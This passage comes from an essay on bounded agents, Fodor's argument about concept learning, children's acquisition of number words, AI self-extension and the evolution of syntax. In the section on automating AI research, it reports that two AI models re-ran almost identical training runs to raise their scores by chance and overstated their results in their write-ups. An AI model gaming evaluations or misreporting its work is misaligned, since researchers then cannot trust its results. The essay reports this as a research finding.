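circuits. The table gives the number of gates at which this formula first allows enough circuits for all the plans. With noticeably fewer gates, most plans have no circuit.

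| Sensors | Situations | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 31,000 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 20 million |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 15 billion |

Ginsberg's example is a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be in more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and a universal plan must specify an action for each.

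The counting argument proves less than it seems to. As Ginsberg acknowledges, a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, so the count applies to planners too. Most of the plans counted assign actions to situations without any pattern, so no compact design could produce them. Ginsberg exempts planners because people can evidently work out what to do, and a program might do so in a similar way if the world behaves predictably.

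In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, David Chapman (1989) replied that predictability helps circuits too. The same counting argument would imply that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit.

To demonstrate this, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead (also philosophers' name for Block's machine). It can copy any stack of blocks it is shown, and Chapman ran it with 45 blocks, which have 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, possible arrangements. Blockhead has a simulated visual system and a control circuit of only 152 gates. The circuit moves a few markers that each mark a point in the scene. One is on the block to copy, another is on a loose block with the same letter, and a third is on top of anything piled on the loose block. Blockhead moves that pile to the table block by block, puts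 the loose block in place, moves the first marker up to the next block and starts again.

Blockhead therefore needs neither a planner nor a table with an entry for each arrangement. Its markers let the same gates handle any block, much as a variable lets one rule apply to any person, and the markers' positions act as a small memory.

Schoppers's own plans also relied on something similar. With N blocks there are roughly Nᴺ situations, but Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, found that universal plans grow only in proportion to N³. Going from 10 blocks to 20 raises Nᴺ from ten billion to about 10²⁶, but makes N³ only eight times larger. Schoppers attributed this slower growth to variables that the agent binds to objects as it acts. Both replies to Ginsberg thus avoid an enormous table by including a mechanism that a plain table lacks.

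### Small or fast

Variables cannot keep every universal plan small. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström asked when a plan can be both small and fast, meaning that its size and the time it takes to choose an action both grow only polynomially with the length of the problem's description.

It is easy to meet either the speed requirement or the size requirement alone. An agent can act quickly by arranging a vast table as a series of yes-or-no questions. With 40 possible facts, it finds the right entry among 2⁴⁰ after 40 questions, but the table is not small. Alternatively, the agent can run a short planning program at every step and carry out only the first action of the plan, though this may be very slow. The planner must look for a shortest plan each time, because otherwise the agent might keep undoing its previous action and never reach the goal.

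Jonsson and Bäckström proved that no method meets both requirements for all planning problems unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, related to P ≠ NP, is false. This holds even when actions never delete facts and have at most two preconditions, so every solvable problem has a fairly short solution.

The proof turns logical formulas into planning problems. For all formulas with n variables, the actions and the goal are the same, and the initial state records which formula the agent has to satisfy. The agent can reach the goal only if some assignment of true and false makes the formula true. An agent following a small, fast universal plan would find out within about 8n³ + 2n actions whether such an assignment exists. One compact plan would then work for all formulas with n variables, which the conjecture rules out.

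The theorem's planner is the small but slow option, so deliberation saves memory but takes more time. The theorem does not show that a deliberating agent can solve hard problems quickly.

A comparable result for parity doesn't depend on any conjecture. A two-state machine can determine whether an odd number of inputs are on if it reads them one at a time. A circuit that takes all n inputs at once might instead use a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates. With two layers, each AND gate recognises some pattern of inputs and an OR gate combines the results. Every AND gate must check all n inputs, since changing an unchecked input would change the parity but not the gate's output. Each AND gate therefore recognises just one pattern, so the circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them, or 524,288 for 20 inputs.

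Extra layers help, but Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that for any fixed number of layers, the number of gates needed to compute parity still grows exponentially, in √n for three layers and in the cube root of n for four. Parity over a fixed number of inputs is a finite task, and a machine that can take a step for each input can do it easily. A design that must answer in a fixed number of steps, however many inputs there are, has to be very large to do it.

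### Who fills in the table?

The objection also assumes that the right responses are already in the table. In Block's example, a team of people has to imagine every conversation. Schoppers used a planner, and Rosenschein and Kaelbling used a compiler that constructs proofs. The finished agent can do without the stronger mechanism because its makers used one beforehand. Sloman's learner driver is similar, except that the agent itself deliberated earlier in its life.

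An agent could instead fill in its table from experience, but it would need a great many examples. Parity with 20 inputs, for example, has 1,048,576 cases. After 100,000 random examples, the table contains about 9% of them, and if the agent guesses the rest, it gets 55% of all cases right. After a million examples, the table contains 61% of the cases and the agent gets 81% of all cases right.

Copying the answer from the most similar case in the table does not help, because two cases that differ in a single input always have opposite answers.

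A learner that assumes the answer is the parity of *some* of the inputs needs about 22 random examples on average to find out which ones. There are about a million such rules, and a new example usually eliminates half of those that remain. But the assumption has to come from somewhere, and for most tasks a suitable one is much harder to find.

The agent may also meet situations that the table leaves out. Block's machine would have no replies about events that happened after its programmers finished their work. Block suggests that the programmers could make it imitate someone like Robinson Crusoe, who has heard no news for 25 years, or keep reprogramming it.

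Ginsberg makes a similar point about the baby and the blocks. If the baby keeps moving the first block while the robot fetches the second, a universal plan may have the robot put it back again and again. A person would try something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. The sensible choice may depend on whose baby it is, which a block-stacking robot's inputs would probably not include.

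Chapman admitted that Pengi, the program on which Blockhead was modelled, also cannot recognise some kinds of novel situation. He hoped that an ability to learn from practice would help, and accepted that many tasks require people to make and use plans.

### When a table is the better design

The objection holds for small, stable niches. A table of 15 bracket sequences is enough for nesting up to three deep. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 positions, so a player can look up a perfect move in each without thinking ahead. Here a stack or a planner would use more resources and add new ways to fail without giving the agent any ability it needs.

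Tables can also be useful in larger niches when speed matters. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes universal plans as stores of ready-made reactions, which use more memory but make the average response faster. Ginsberg does not object to this. He accepts fixed reactions for activities such as walking and thinks an agent can reasonably prepare for every likely contingency, but he objects to preparing for every possible one.

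Human language may also seem to support the objection, because people rarely nest clauses deeply. The linguist Fred Karlsson reported in 2007 that clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses go at most three deep in writing and two in speech. Even if there were ten kinds of dependency instead of two, a machine would need to distinguish only 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 sequences of open clauses. A finite-state machine could easily do that, so what people normally say and write does not prove that they have anything like a stack.

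The same case is harder to make for planning. A player who considers 30 moves at each step and looks three steps ahead has 27,000 sequences to compare. Even a planner this shallow can be impossible to replace with a table, because the table would need an answer for every position from which the player might have to look ahead, and chess has far too many to list.

### What "cannot" means for a bounded agent

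A claim that a finite agent cannot do something has to specify the limits on its memory, time and experience. A finite-state machine can check brackets nested 20 deep using a table of eight million entries, which fits easily on a phone. A billion entries allow a depth of 26, and a trillion only 36, while a stack needs just ten more cells to cover those last ten levels. The table has no fixed maximum depth, but it grows so steeply with depth that more memory soon makes little difference.

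The proofs about unlimited tasks are still useful for finite agents because they show which designs will need ever more machinery as a task grows, though not when that growth becomes impractical. A proof that a table can't handle the unlimited task is no reason to avoid one in a niche where three levels are enough.

An agent that lacks memory also differs from one that lacks a method. Block points out that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted 500 years. He grants that if we ignore death, distraction and limits on memory, people probably have an unlimited ability to converse that his machine lacks. But to describe this ability, we have to separate the mechanism that handles language from the memory it uses, and we can't work out how to do that from behaviour alone.

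One way to distinguish a finite stack machine from a table is to add memory and see whether the agent can do more without further instruction. A stack machine with extra cells can immediately handle more deeply nested brackets, whereas extra space in a table stays blank until something fills it in. He and Wu's string-reversing network passed a test of this kind.

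## Can a learner acquire a more powerful representation than it started with?

An agent can do without a mechanism if its makers have used that mechanism to fill in a table for it. Children, however, seem to gain new abilities without a designer's help. A two-year-old may be able to recite the number words but not hand over three toys when asked. A few years later, the same child can do exact arithmetic. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning can never give anyone a more expressive system of representation than the one they started with.

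### Fodor's argument

Fodor, who later wrote a critique of neural networks with Zenon Pylyshyn, held that people think in an internal "language of thought". He argued for this in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and defended it in October 1975 at Royaumont, in a debate between Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget. The proceedings appeared in 1980 as Piattelli-Palmarini's *Language and Learning*.

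Piaget thought that children pass through stages, each with a logical structure that contains the previous one and goes beyond it. Fodor set out to show that if the later stages really are more powerful, children can't reach them by learning. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To learn a concept, a learner forms hypotheses about what it applies to and tests them against examples.
2. A learner can form only hypotheses that it can state in the internal language it already has.
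3. If it can state the correct hypothesis, its language can already express the concept.
4. Learning therefore cannot increase what the language can express.

In a typical experiment on concept learning, people look at shapes and work out which are "daxes". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. Someone who can think "small", "red" and "or" can combine them and check the result against the examples. They learn what "dax" means, but they could already think "small or red".

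Statistical learning does not avoid the problem. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability, then multiplies it by a factor that depends on how well the hypothesis predicts each observation, so a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays there. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) points out that neural networks are similarly limited, because training only chooses among weight settings that the network's design already allowed.

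Fodor's example was a child who moves from propositional logic to logic with quantifiers. To learn "every", the child would have to confirm something like "'every dog barks' is true if and only if every dog barks", which already uses "every". A child with only propositional logic could try "Rex barks and Fido barks and Spot barks" instead. This works if those are the only three dogs, but fails when there is a fourth. As Piattelli Palmarini (2019) writes in *Reflections on Piaget*, no number of observations that this A is a B will produce "all As are Bs" in a mind without a quantifier.

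Fodor's conclusions became more extreme over time. In 1981 he argued that most everyday words have no definition in simpler terms, so concepts such as CARBURETOR are probably innate too. At a 2005 symposium, *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, he argued that even definable concepts can't be learned. To test the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men, a learner must think about unmarried men, and Fodor held that anyone who can do this already has the concept BACHELOR.

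This last version seems too strong, because someone may be able to combine two ideas without ever having done so. Fodor himself had suggested in 1981 that a learner might at first have a new combination only as a hypothesis, and be able to use it in reasoning and memory once they had confirmed it. Even on this milder view, the combination adds nothing to what the learner's language can express. Only the 1975 argument concerns the limits of what that language can express.

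### Learning without hypotheses

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey rejects the first step. Her example in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014) is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. A nestling watches the night sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the centre of rotation, which marks north. In a planetarium where the sky turns around some other point, the nestling learns that point instead. The bird never weighs one candidate for north against another, so it tests no hypotheses.

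The bunting is a good counterexample to the claim that all learning is hypothesis testing, but a weaker one to Fodor's conclusion, because the bird already has mechanisms for finding the centre of rotation and for steering by it. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that the bird may only be tuning an innate representation.

In Carey's kangaroo example, someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can form the concept of an animal of the same kind as that one, without being able to define the kind. Carey argues that this increases expressive power, because the person could not think about kangaroos before. This is right in the sense that a language can draw new distinctions if it gains a predicate its old vocabulary cannot define. But a mind limited to propositional logic could add a thousand statements like "there is a kangaroo here" and still have no quantifier. The example explains how a learner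 can gain new vocabulary, but not how it could gain new logical machinery.

At the 2005 symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler also argued that babies don't start by testing hypotheses, because they have no concepts in which to state them. In Mandler's account, babies instead redescribe what they see using about 16 innate spatial notions, such as contact, container and the start of a path. They might describe an animal as something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. The resulting concepts are still combinations of innate parts.

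Seymour Papert, who had worked with Piaget, presented a perceptron as a counterexample in the 1975 debate. It judged whether a picture contained one connected figure or several by adding up the angles through which the figures' edges turn. The total is 360 degrees for one figure and 720 for two. No part of the machine detected connectedness, so Papert said that the concept was built out of other things rather than innate or learned. Fodor and Chomsky replied that the machine had the concept because it applied the concept correctly.

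The system in Papert's example judges connectedness correctly only for figures without holes. A ring's outer edge adds 360 degrees to the total and its inner edge subtracts 360, so a ring beside a disc gives the same total as a disc alone. Minsky and Papert had proved in *Perceptrons* that such a system cannot decide connectedness in general if there is any fixed limit on how many points each detector examines. Papert's example does show that an ability need not be located in any one part of a system. But the detectors and the unit that adds up their outputs were there from the beginning, and training only set the weights.

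### How children learn the number words

Carey's main case is the number words. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three" up to about ten, but when asked for a number of toys they just grab some. They then go through a series of stages:

- They give one toy when asked for one, and a handful when asked for any other number.
- Several months later they also get two right, and later still three. Some children go through a further stage at four.
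- Usually at some point between three and a half and four, they start to count out the right number for any word they can count to.

According to Carey, infants have two ways of representing number. They can keep track of up to three or four individual objects, and they can estimate the size of larger sets. How well they can tell two larger sets apart depends on the ratio between them, so 8 is easy to tell from 16 but hard to tell from 9. Neither system can represent the number seven exactly.

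Carey calls the process that takes children beyond these systems Quinean bootstrapping. The child first learns the count list like a rhyme, as a series of words in order but without meaning. The child then links "one", "two" and "three" to memories of small sets, notices that the next word in the list goes with a set of one more object, and extends this pattern to the rest of the list. The words serve as placeholders until they gain meaning from their position in the list.

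The philosopher Georges Rey objected that this is circular. To extend the pattern, the child must be able to think something like "the next word means one more", so the child's language can already express it. The examples also fit countless other patterns. For example, the words might start again after "five", much as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" applies to green things until a certain date and to blue things afterwards. Cognition and Culture's *Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?* explains that Carey has to show both how the placeholders get their meaning and that this meaning is entirely new.

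Rey thinks a child already *possesses* any concept they are able to come to use, and that bootstrapping can at most make it *manifest*, or ready for use. Carey replies that in this sense everyone is born possessing every concept they will ever use, including QUARK, and that nobody would dispute this. Carey cares about which representations a baby can actually use, because only these can be inputs to learning. Psychologists have to discover by experiment which of the countless other patterns children consider, and Carey's theory does not have to justify the child's choice.

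Carey accepts that she could no longer claim that learning to count increases expressive power if infants turned out to have the resources for Gottlob Frege's construction of arithmetic. Propositional logic cannot express arithmetic, but Frege showed that quantified logic can if one adds the principle that two sets have the same number of members when they can be paired off one to one. Carey guesses that infants' logic is mostly implicit in how they process information, and that they need bootstrapping to turn it into something they can reason with. The dispute about number therefore depends partly on Fodor's original question about quantifiers.

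The final stage may also be less of a breakthrough than Carey's account suggests. Davidson, Eng and Barner reported in 2012 that many children who can count out sets correctly do not know that if one object is added to a set, the next number word gives its new size. These children may have learned a procedure for counting before understanding why it works.

### A program that learns to count

Piantadosi (2011) built a computer model of this process, which he published with Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman the following year. The learner receives pairs of sets and number words, and looks for a rule that gives the right word for each set. It builds rules from a stock of primitive operations, which include:

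- tests for whether a set has exactly one, two or three members
- operations on sets, such as removing one member
- "if", "and", "or" and "not"
- moving to the next or previous word in the count list
- recursion, which lets a rule call itself

The learner prefers short rules that fit the data well. At first it does best with a rule that covers only sets of one. It then adds two and three, as children do. Finally it switches to a rule like this one:

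*If the set has one member, the answer is "one". Otherwise, remove a member, use this same rule to find the word for the remaining set, and answer with the next word in the list.*

For a set of three, the rule removes one member at a time until only one is left. The answer for a set of one is "one", so the answer for two is "two" and the answer for three is "three". The same few instructions work for every word in the list.

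The learner changes rules suddenly even though the evidence builds up steadily. Suppose there are ten number words, and people use the right one 75% of the time and otherwise pick one of the ten at random. The learner is choosing between the recursive rule and a rule that covers only sets of up to three and guesses at random for the rest. For a set of four or more, the probability of hearing the right word is 77.5% under the recursive rule and 10% under the limited one, so each correctly named large set multiplies the odds in favour of the recursive rule by 7.75. If the learner starts with odds of a million to one against the recursive rule, because it is more complex, the probabilities change as follows.

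| Correctly named large sets | Probability of the recursive rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 6 | 18% |
| 7 | 63% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 9 | 99% |

Nearly all the change happens between the fifth example and the eighth. A child who used whichever rule was more probable would switch at the seventh and suddenly get much better at the larger numbers. Neither the learner nor the set of rules it can express changes at that point. A child's sudden grasp of counting is therefore weak evidence that the child has a new mechanism.

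The model is a partial answer to Rey's objection. None of the primitives means "seven", yet the learner can build a rule that correctly names a set of seven. A rule that went back to "one" after "five" would need extra instructions and would fit badly once the learner met larger sets.

But the model does not refute Fodor, because Piantadosi gave the learner recursion from the start. Without it, the learner would have to add a separate case for every number. Recursion was one of Sloman's examples of a feature that a design either has or lacks.

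### Latent power and usable power

A language is universal if it can express every computation a Turing machine can carry out. Two basic operations, called S and K, are enough for this if expressions can be applied to one another. Logicians have known of this system since the 1920s.

Rule and Piantadosi think it unlikely that people can gain expressive power, even in theory, because human thought is probably universal from the start. Fodor's conclusion would then be true but would matter much less. No program written in Python can increase what Python can express, yet people write useful new ones all the time. The innate stock of concepts could also be small. If Fodor's later arguments are right, nearly all of the 1.4 million entries in the English Wiktionary stand for innate concepts, but a learner with a universal language could build those concepts from a few primitives. Fodor would object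 that nobody has managed to define most of these words. Rule and Piantadosi reply that concepts may be made of computational parts that are not themselves concepts and have no names.

A universal language can express far more than its user will ever find. Suppose a learner has four primitive operations and can check a million expressions a second. It can check all 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 expressions of ten symbols in about a second. Checking all of the roughly 10¹⁸ expressions of 30 symbols would take more than 36,000 years.

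Now suppose the 30 symbols the learner needs are one ten-symbol pattern repeated three times. If the pattern is useful on its own, the learner may find it in the first second and give it a one-symbol name. With five symbols now available, there are only 5³ = 125 three-symbol expressions, and one of them is the solution. The name makes the solution quick to find without changing what the language can express.

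Sloman made a similar distinction in 1996 between the power a system has at a particular time and its potential to gain more through learning and self-modification. A learner with limited time can gain much usable power without gaining any theoretical power.

This reply to Fodor works only if the starting language is powerful enough. Abbreviations cannot take a learner from propositional logic to quantifiers, because each abbreviation stands for something the learner could already express. A learner whose starting language is too weak needs some other way to gain expressive power.

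### Growth, notation and culture

Fodor told the 2005 symposium that showing a concept is not learned does not show that it is innate, because a person might acquire it in some other way. He had earlier discussed maturation, such as the growth of working memory, as one possibility. If a child's brain grew a mechanism for quantifiers at the age of two, the child would gain a more powerful representation without testing a hypothesis. Sloman's example of large changes within one individual is frogspawn that becomes a tadpole and then a frog.

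It is harder to explain why the new concept usually fits the experience that produced it. People generally acquire the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs, which would be a strange coincidence if experience merely set off a blind process in the brain. Fodor suggested in 2008 that people learn what a typical doorknob is like, and the brain then supplies the concept automatically. Antony's *Not rational, but not brutely causal either* (2020) proposes a third kind of process, which involves no inference from evidence but still connects experience and concept in an intelligible way. An earlier reply to Fodor, *On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures* (1986), argues that more powerful structures could emerge through self-organization, and illustrates the idea with a simple neural network. Neither paper demonstrates that a child has acquired quantifiers in the way it proposes.

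People can also extend their abilities by storing information outside their heads. Someone who can remember only a few digits at a time can multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper. Outside storage, like a Turing machine's tape, can let a system perform kinds of computation that it couldn't perform with its internal memory alone. But the system also needs instructions for reading and writing, which a learner must still either start with or acquire.

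Culture supplies many such tools, including the count list that Carey's account depends on. Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2008 that speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language with no words for exact numbers, could match a visible row of objects one for one but made more mistakes when they had to remember how many there had been. This suggests that number words help people remember exact quantities but are not needed to compare sets exactly.

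Sloman suggests treating a lasting society as a self-modifying agent whose architecture is spread across its members. Such a society can learn things that no individual could, because learning them takes longer than a lifetime or depends on people interacting. Carey points out that mathematicians took more than 2,000 years after the beginnings of formal logic to construct the whole numbers from more basic principles. Frege published his notation for quantifiers just as late, in 1879, though people had been saying "every" and "some" for thousands of years. The notation let mathematicians write down and check arguments that were hard to follow in ordinary language, but people could probably already think about every member of a group without it.

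### Could a system invent its own languages?

Sloman asked in 1996 whether an artificial system that started out able to write programs in assembly language, the code closest to what a machine runs, could extend itself by inventing languages such as Lisp or Prolog. He also asked whether it could invent a new kind of operating system. He considered this an open question.

Fodor's argument does not rule out a learner that starts with assembly language and develops Lisp, because assembly language on a computer with enough memory is already universal and Lisp adds no theoretical power to it. Lisp does make some programs much shorter and easier to find. Human programmers made this move when they wrote the first compilers in low-level code and later wrote compilers in the new languages. The open part of Sloman's question is whether a machine could recognize the need for a new language and design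 a good one without human guidance.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of a related ability, inventing new methods for AI research. The research group Epoch AI gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new method of post-training, the further training that a language model receives after learning to predict text. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

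On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would improve their scores, and their write-ups overstated how new and useful the methods were.

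Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still did not match it, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. The models therefore had difficulties beyond coming up with the idea. The results also provide little evidence about expressive power, because the models could write any program, including the one the human researchers wrote.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

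AI systems have done better when the goal is clear and the method can build on existing ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol post-trained Luna from a fairly vague prompt. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that improved by more than 15% on the best human version of a piece of code used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Expert engineers said its strategy was similar to the best human ones but better executed. The essay contrasts this with deeper innovations such as Muon, a human-designed method for adjusting a network's weights, which cut the training time in a public contest from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

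A robotics experiment shows more clearly what can stop a system from extending itself. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) let AI agents rewrite a simulated robot's software for 123 rounds. The robot's main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The agents could write new skills in code and install outside models for tasks such as recognising objects. Humans could repair only the system that tested and recorded the agents' work.

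The agents did discover one missing ability. The condiments started out of the robot's view, and once the testing system reported this correctly, an agent asked for a model that could choose where to look. The agent found a bug in that model, asked for a fix and built a working search skill.

The robot's vision models could find shelves but could not reliably tell which one was on top. The agent that wrote the robot's skills tried to supply the missing concept in code, with rules about edges, recesses and neighbouring regions. The skill grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. The agent worked from two recorded failures, and in all 27 attempts its rules fixed the same one but not the other. Wang calls this "semantic displacement", because code that fits particular scenes takes the place of a concept that the system lacks.

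Wang lists expressibility among the conditions for self-improvement, meaning that a solution must exist within what the agent is allowed to change. This is a looser idea than an expressive boundary. Code is universal, so some program could in principle have recognised the top shelf, but the agent had no practical way to find it by adding rules. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, identified the right shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried, taking about a second for each.

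The agent that wrote the code was itself a vision-language model, and it received pictures of every failure. It could probably see which shelf was on top, but it could tell the robot only by writing code. It kept asking for improvements to the existing vision model and never proposed replacing it with a different type. The agents installed vision-language models for the shelf problem only after a human suggested it, and then registered them under a group of skills whose code never called them.

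## Can evolution cross such a boundary by small steps?

Fodor argued that nobody can learn to think with quantifiers unless they can already do so. If he was right, people owe this ability to biology, and some of their ancestors must have lacked it. Evolution usually proceeds in small steps, and the organisms at every stage have to survive. When two designs have no working design in between, it is hard to see how a lineage could get from one to the other.

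Darwin thought that no such boundary separates humans from other animals. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he called the difference between their minds immense, but "one of degree and not of kind". *A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin’s-Mistake Debate* divides his position into two claims. The first is that human and animal minds are continuous, and the second is that if they were not, the human mind could not be the product of mutation and natural selection. Someone who rejects both claims can believe that the human mind is discontinuous with other minds and still evolved by mutation and natural selection.

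### Roles and what fills them

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli take this view in *Darwin's mistake* (2008). They accept that animals have structured representations. Scrub-jays remember what food they hid, where and when, and a baboon that can represent one companion as dominant over another can also represent the reverse. But Penn and colleagues think that only humans can represent a role separately from what fills it. Mothers don't share a particular look, so a mind that groups them by role has to represent the relation itself, and it can then compare that relation with others. Preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

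Variable binding means temporarily joining a role to whatever fills it, so the proposed gap concerns a mechanism. Several animal experiments bear on whether other species have this mechanism.

In one test, an animal sees a pair of pictures and has to choose between two other pairs. If the first two pictures are identical, it should choose the identical pair, and if they differ, it should choose the pair that differs. All the pictures are new, so the animal has to match the relation between them. Joël Fagot and colleagues reported in 2001 that two baboons and two people learned a version with 16 pictures in each display. When the first display shrank to two pictures, the people did as well as before. The baboons did too when the two pictures were the same, but they did no better than chance when the pictures differed.

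Penn and colleagues think the baboons were judging how much variety each display contained. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 0 bits for identical pictures, 4 bits for 16 different ones and 1 bit for two different ones. An animal that compared amounts of variety would easily tell 4 bits from 0, but would find it much harder to tell 1 bit from 0. It could pass the original test without a concept of "different".

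Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie, in a commentary published with the article, point out that some chimpanzees pass with only two pictures. In a 1997 study of five chimpanzees, four had already learned symbols, either for "same" and "different" or for numbers. Those four passed, and the fifth, which had no such training, failed. Three-year-olds also respond at random, but do far better if they hear a word for the relation, even an invented one. Gentner and Christie conclude that the difference between humans and apes is graded, and that language and culture make it large. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, likewise suggests that animals might develop more advanced relational thought if they had the experiences that lead up to it in children.

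Penn and colleagues agree that language helps people develop relational thought, but think only humans are born with the potential for it. Decades of language training have not brought any animal close to an ordinary child. Symbols also can't be essential for the two-picture test, because three orangutans and a gorilla passed a similar one without any symbol training.

Another experiment tested whether capuchin monkeys understand cause and effect. In 1994 Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli put food in a transparent tube with a hole in the middle, above a small cup. To get the food, a monkey had to push it out with a stick, away from the hole. One of the four monkeys learned to do this after about 90 trials. When the experimenters turned the tube so that the hole was harmlessly on top, this monkey still avoided it. Three of seven chimpanzees learned the task as adults, but they also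 avoided the harmless hole. Three-year-old children solve the original task within a few trials.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. An animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless hole, so it might do so even if it understood how the trap worked. The psychologist R. Allen Gardner adds that repetitive drill makes people's problem-solving rigid too.

Rooks did better in a version with two holes, only one of which trapped the food. Seven of eight quickly learned which hole to avoid, and one of them, Guillem, also solved new versions that had no visual cue in common with the original. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton emphasise Guillem's success in their commentary, while Penn and colleagues emphasise the failure of the other six and a repeat with seven new rooks, none of which passed the hardest versions. If rooks had no grasp of causes, Guillem could have succeeded only by luck, but luck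 is hard to rule out with only one bird.

The third experiment concerns nested structure. Baboon families are ranked, and so are the females within each family. Bergman and colleagues (2003) played wild baboons recordings that imitated a lower-ranking female defeating a higher-ranking one in a fight. The listeners paid most attention when the two females came from different families, and reacted no more to an upset within a family than to an ordinary fight. The researchers concluded that baboons organise their companions by family and rank in a single hierarchy. Penn and colleagues reply that the listeners may only have learned that upsets between families cause more trouble. They add that an upset between females of very different rank attracted no more attention than one between females close in rank, though it would disturb more of the hierarchy.

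The experiments are consistent with a missing mechanism, but they can't establish an expressive boundary, because each tested only a few animals with particular histories.

### Missing relatives

Even a clear gap between people and chimpanzees would not mean that evolution made a leap. The two lineages separated six or seven million years ago, so roughly 200,000 generations lie between living people and the last ancestor they share with chimpanzees. In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), Thomas Suddendorf argues that the gap looks so sharp because all our closest relatives are extinct. (An autapomorphy is a trait that only one branch of the evolutionary tree has.)

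Penn and colleagues largely agree. In a footnote to their article, they write that all differences in biology are ultimately a matter of degree, and that apparent gaps between living species exist largely because intermediate forms have been lost. After reading the commentaries, they admitted that their title may have been too harsh and suggested "Darwin's Triumph" instead.

But we still don't know what the extinct relatives were like. They may have had weaker forms of every human ability, or some may have had a mechanism that others lacked. Gordon Burghardt's commentary borrows a distinction from the philosopher Mortimer Adler that covers both possibilities. Some differences only look like differences of kind because the intermediate cases are missing. Others are real but arise when something that varies smoothly crosses a threshold, as when water cools and turns to ice. Burghardt thinks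 the human difference described in *Darwin's mistake* comes from crossing such a threshold. Penn and colleagues reject the comparison because human and animal brains differ in more than a single quantity such as size.

### Can there be half of Merge?

The origin of syntax is a better test case, because linguists have proposed an exact operation for it. Chomsky calls this operation Merge. It combines two items, such as words, into a set, which it can then combine with something else. For example, it combines "eat" and "fish" to form {eat, fish}, then combines that set with "will" to form {will, {eat, fish}}.

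Suppose a speaker knows ten words. Combining them two at a time gives 45 pairs, for a total of 55 items. A second round, which can also use the pairs, brings the total to 1,495, and a third brings it to 1,116,775. The operation itself does not limit the number of rounds.

Robert Berwick and Chomsky argued in *Why Only Us* (2016) that Merge has no half-way form, and inferred that it came from a single mutation in one ancestor of everyone alive today. Their earlier paper with Bolhuis and Tattersall, *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), had argued that Merge explains why language is so recent and so stable. On this account, Merge appeared and spread before modern humans left Africa, within about 100,000 years, which seems too short a time for a series of mutations.

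Steven Pinker and Ray Jackendoff replied in 2005 to an earlier version of this view, which held that recursion was the only part of language unique to humans and to language. They argued that much else in language is special too, including its sound system, its words, and grammatical devices such as case and agreement. They thought these features had evolved gradually because they helped people communicate. Someone with words but little grammar can still say something useful, and each new grammatical device makes the message less ambiguous.

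*Minimalism in the Light of Biology* (2019) objects that linguists have packed several properties into Merge. Merge combines items two at a time, can apply to its own output, and can move an item within a sentence, as when "what" comes first in "What will you eat?". If these properties are separable, a creature could combine words in pairs without being able to combine those pairs further. Wild bonobos may do something similar with calls. In 2025, Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that bonobos combine calls in pairs, and that in some pairs one call modifies the meaning of the other.

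Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, argue that even if Merge is indivisible, a single mutation need not have produced it. A brain may need many biological changes before it can perform an operation that is simple to define. Similarly, a lamp is either on or off, but an electrician has to install several parts before it will light.

Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, agree that language as a whole must have evolved in many steps. But they see no justification for dividing Merge itself, and say the two-step evolution that Martins and Boeckx propose would not work.

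Both sides can be partly right. An operation either can or cannot apply to its own output, so in any line of descent there must have been a first individual in whom it could. But this individual may have had very little memory for repeating the operation. With room for only two rounds of combining, ten words give 1,495 items, compared with 55 from one round. The first individual's advantage may therefore have been modest, and later mutations could have enlarged the memory gradually.

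### The odds of one large mutation

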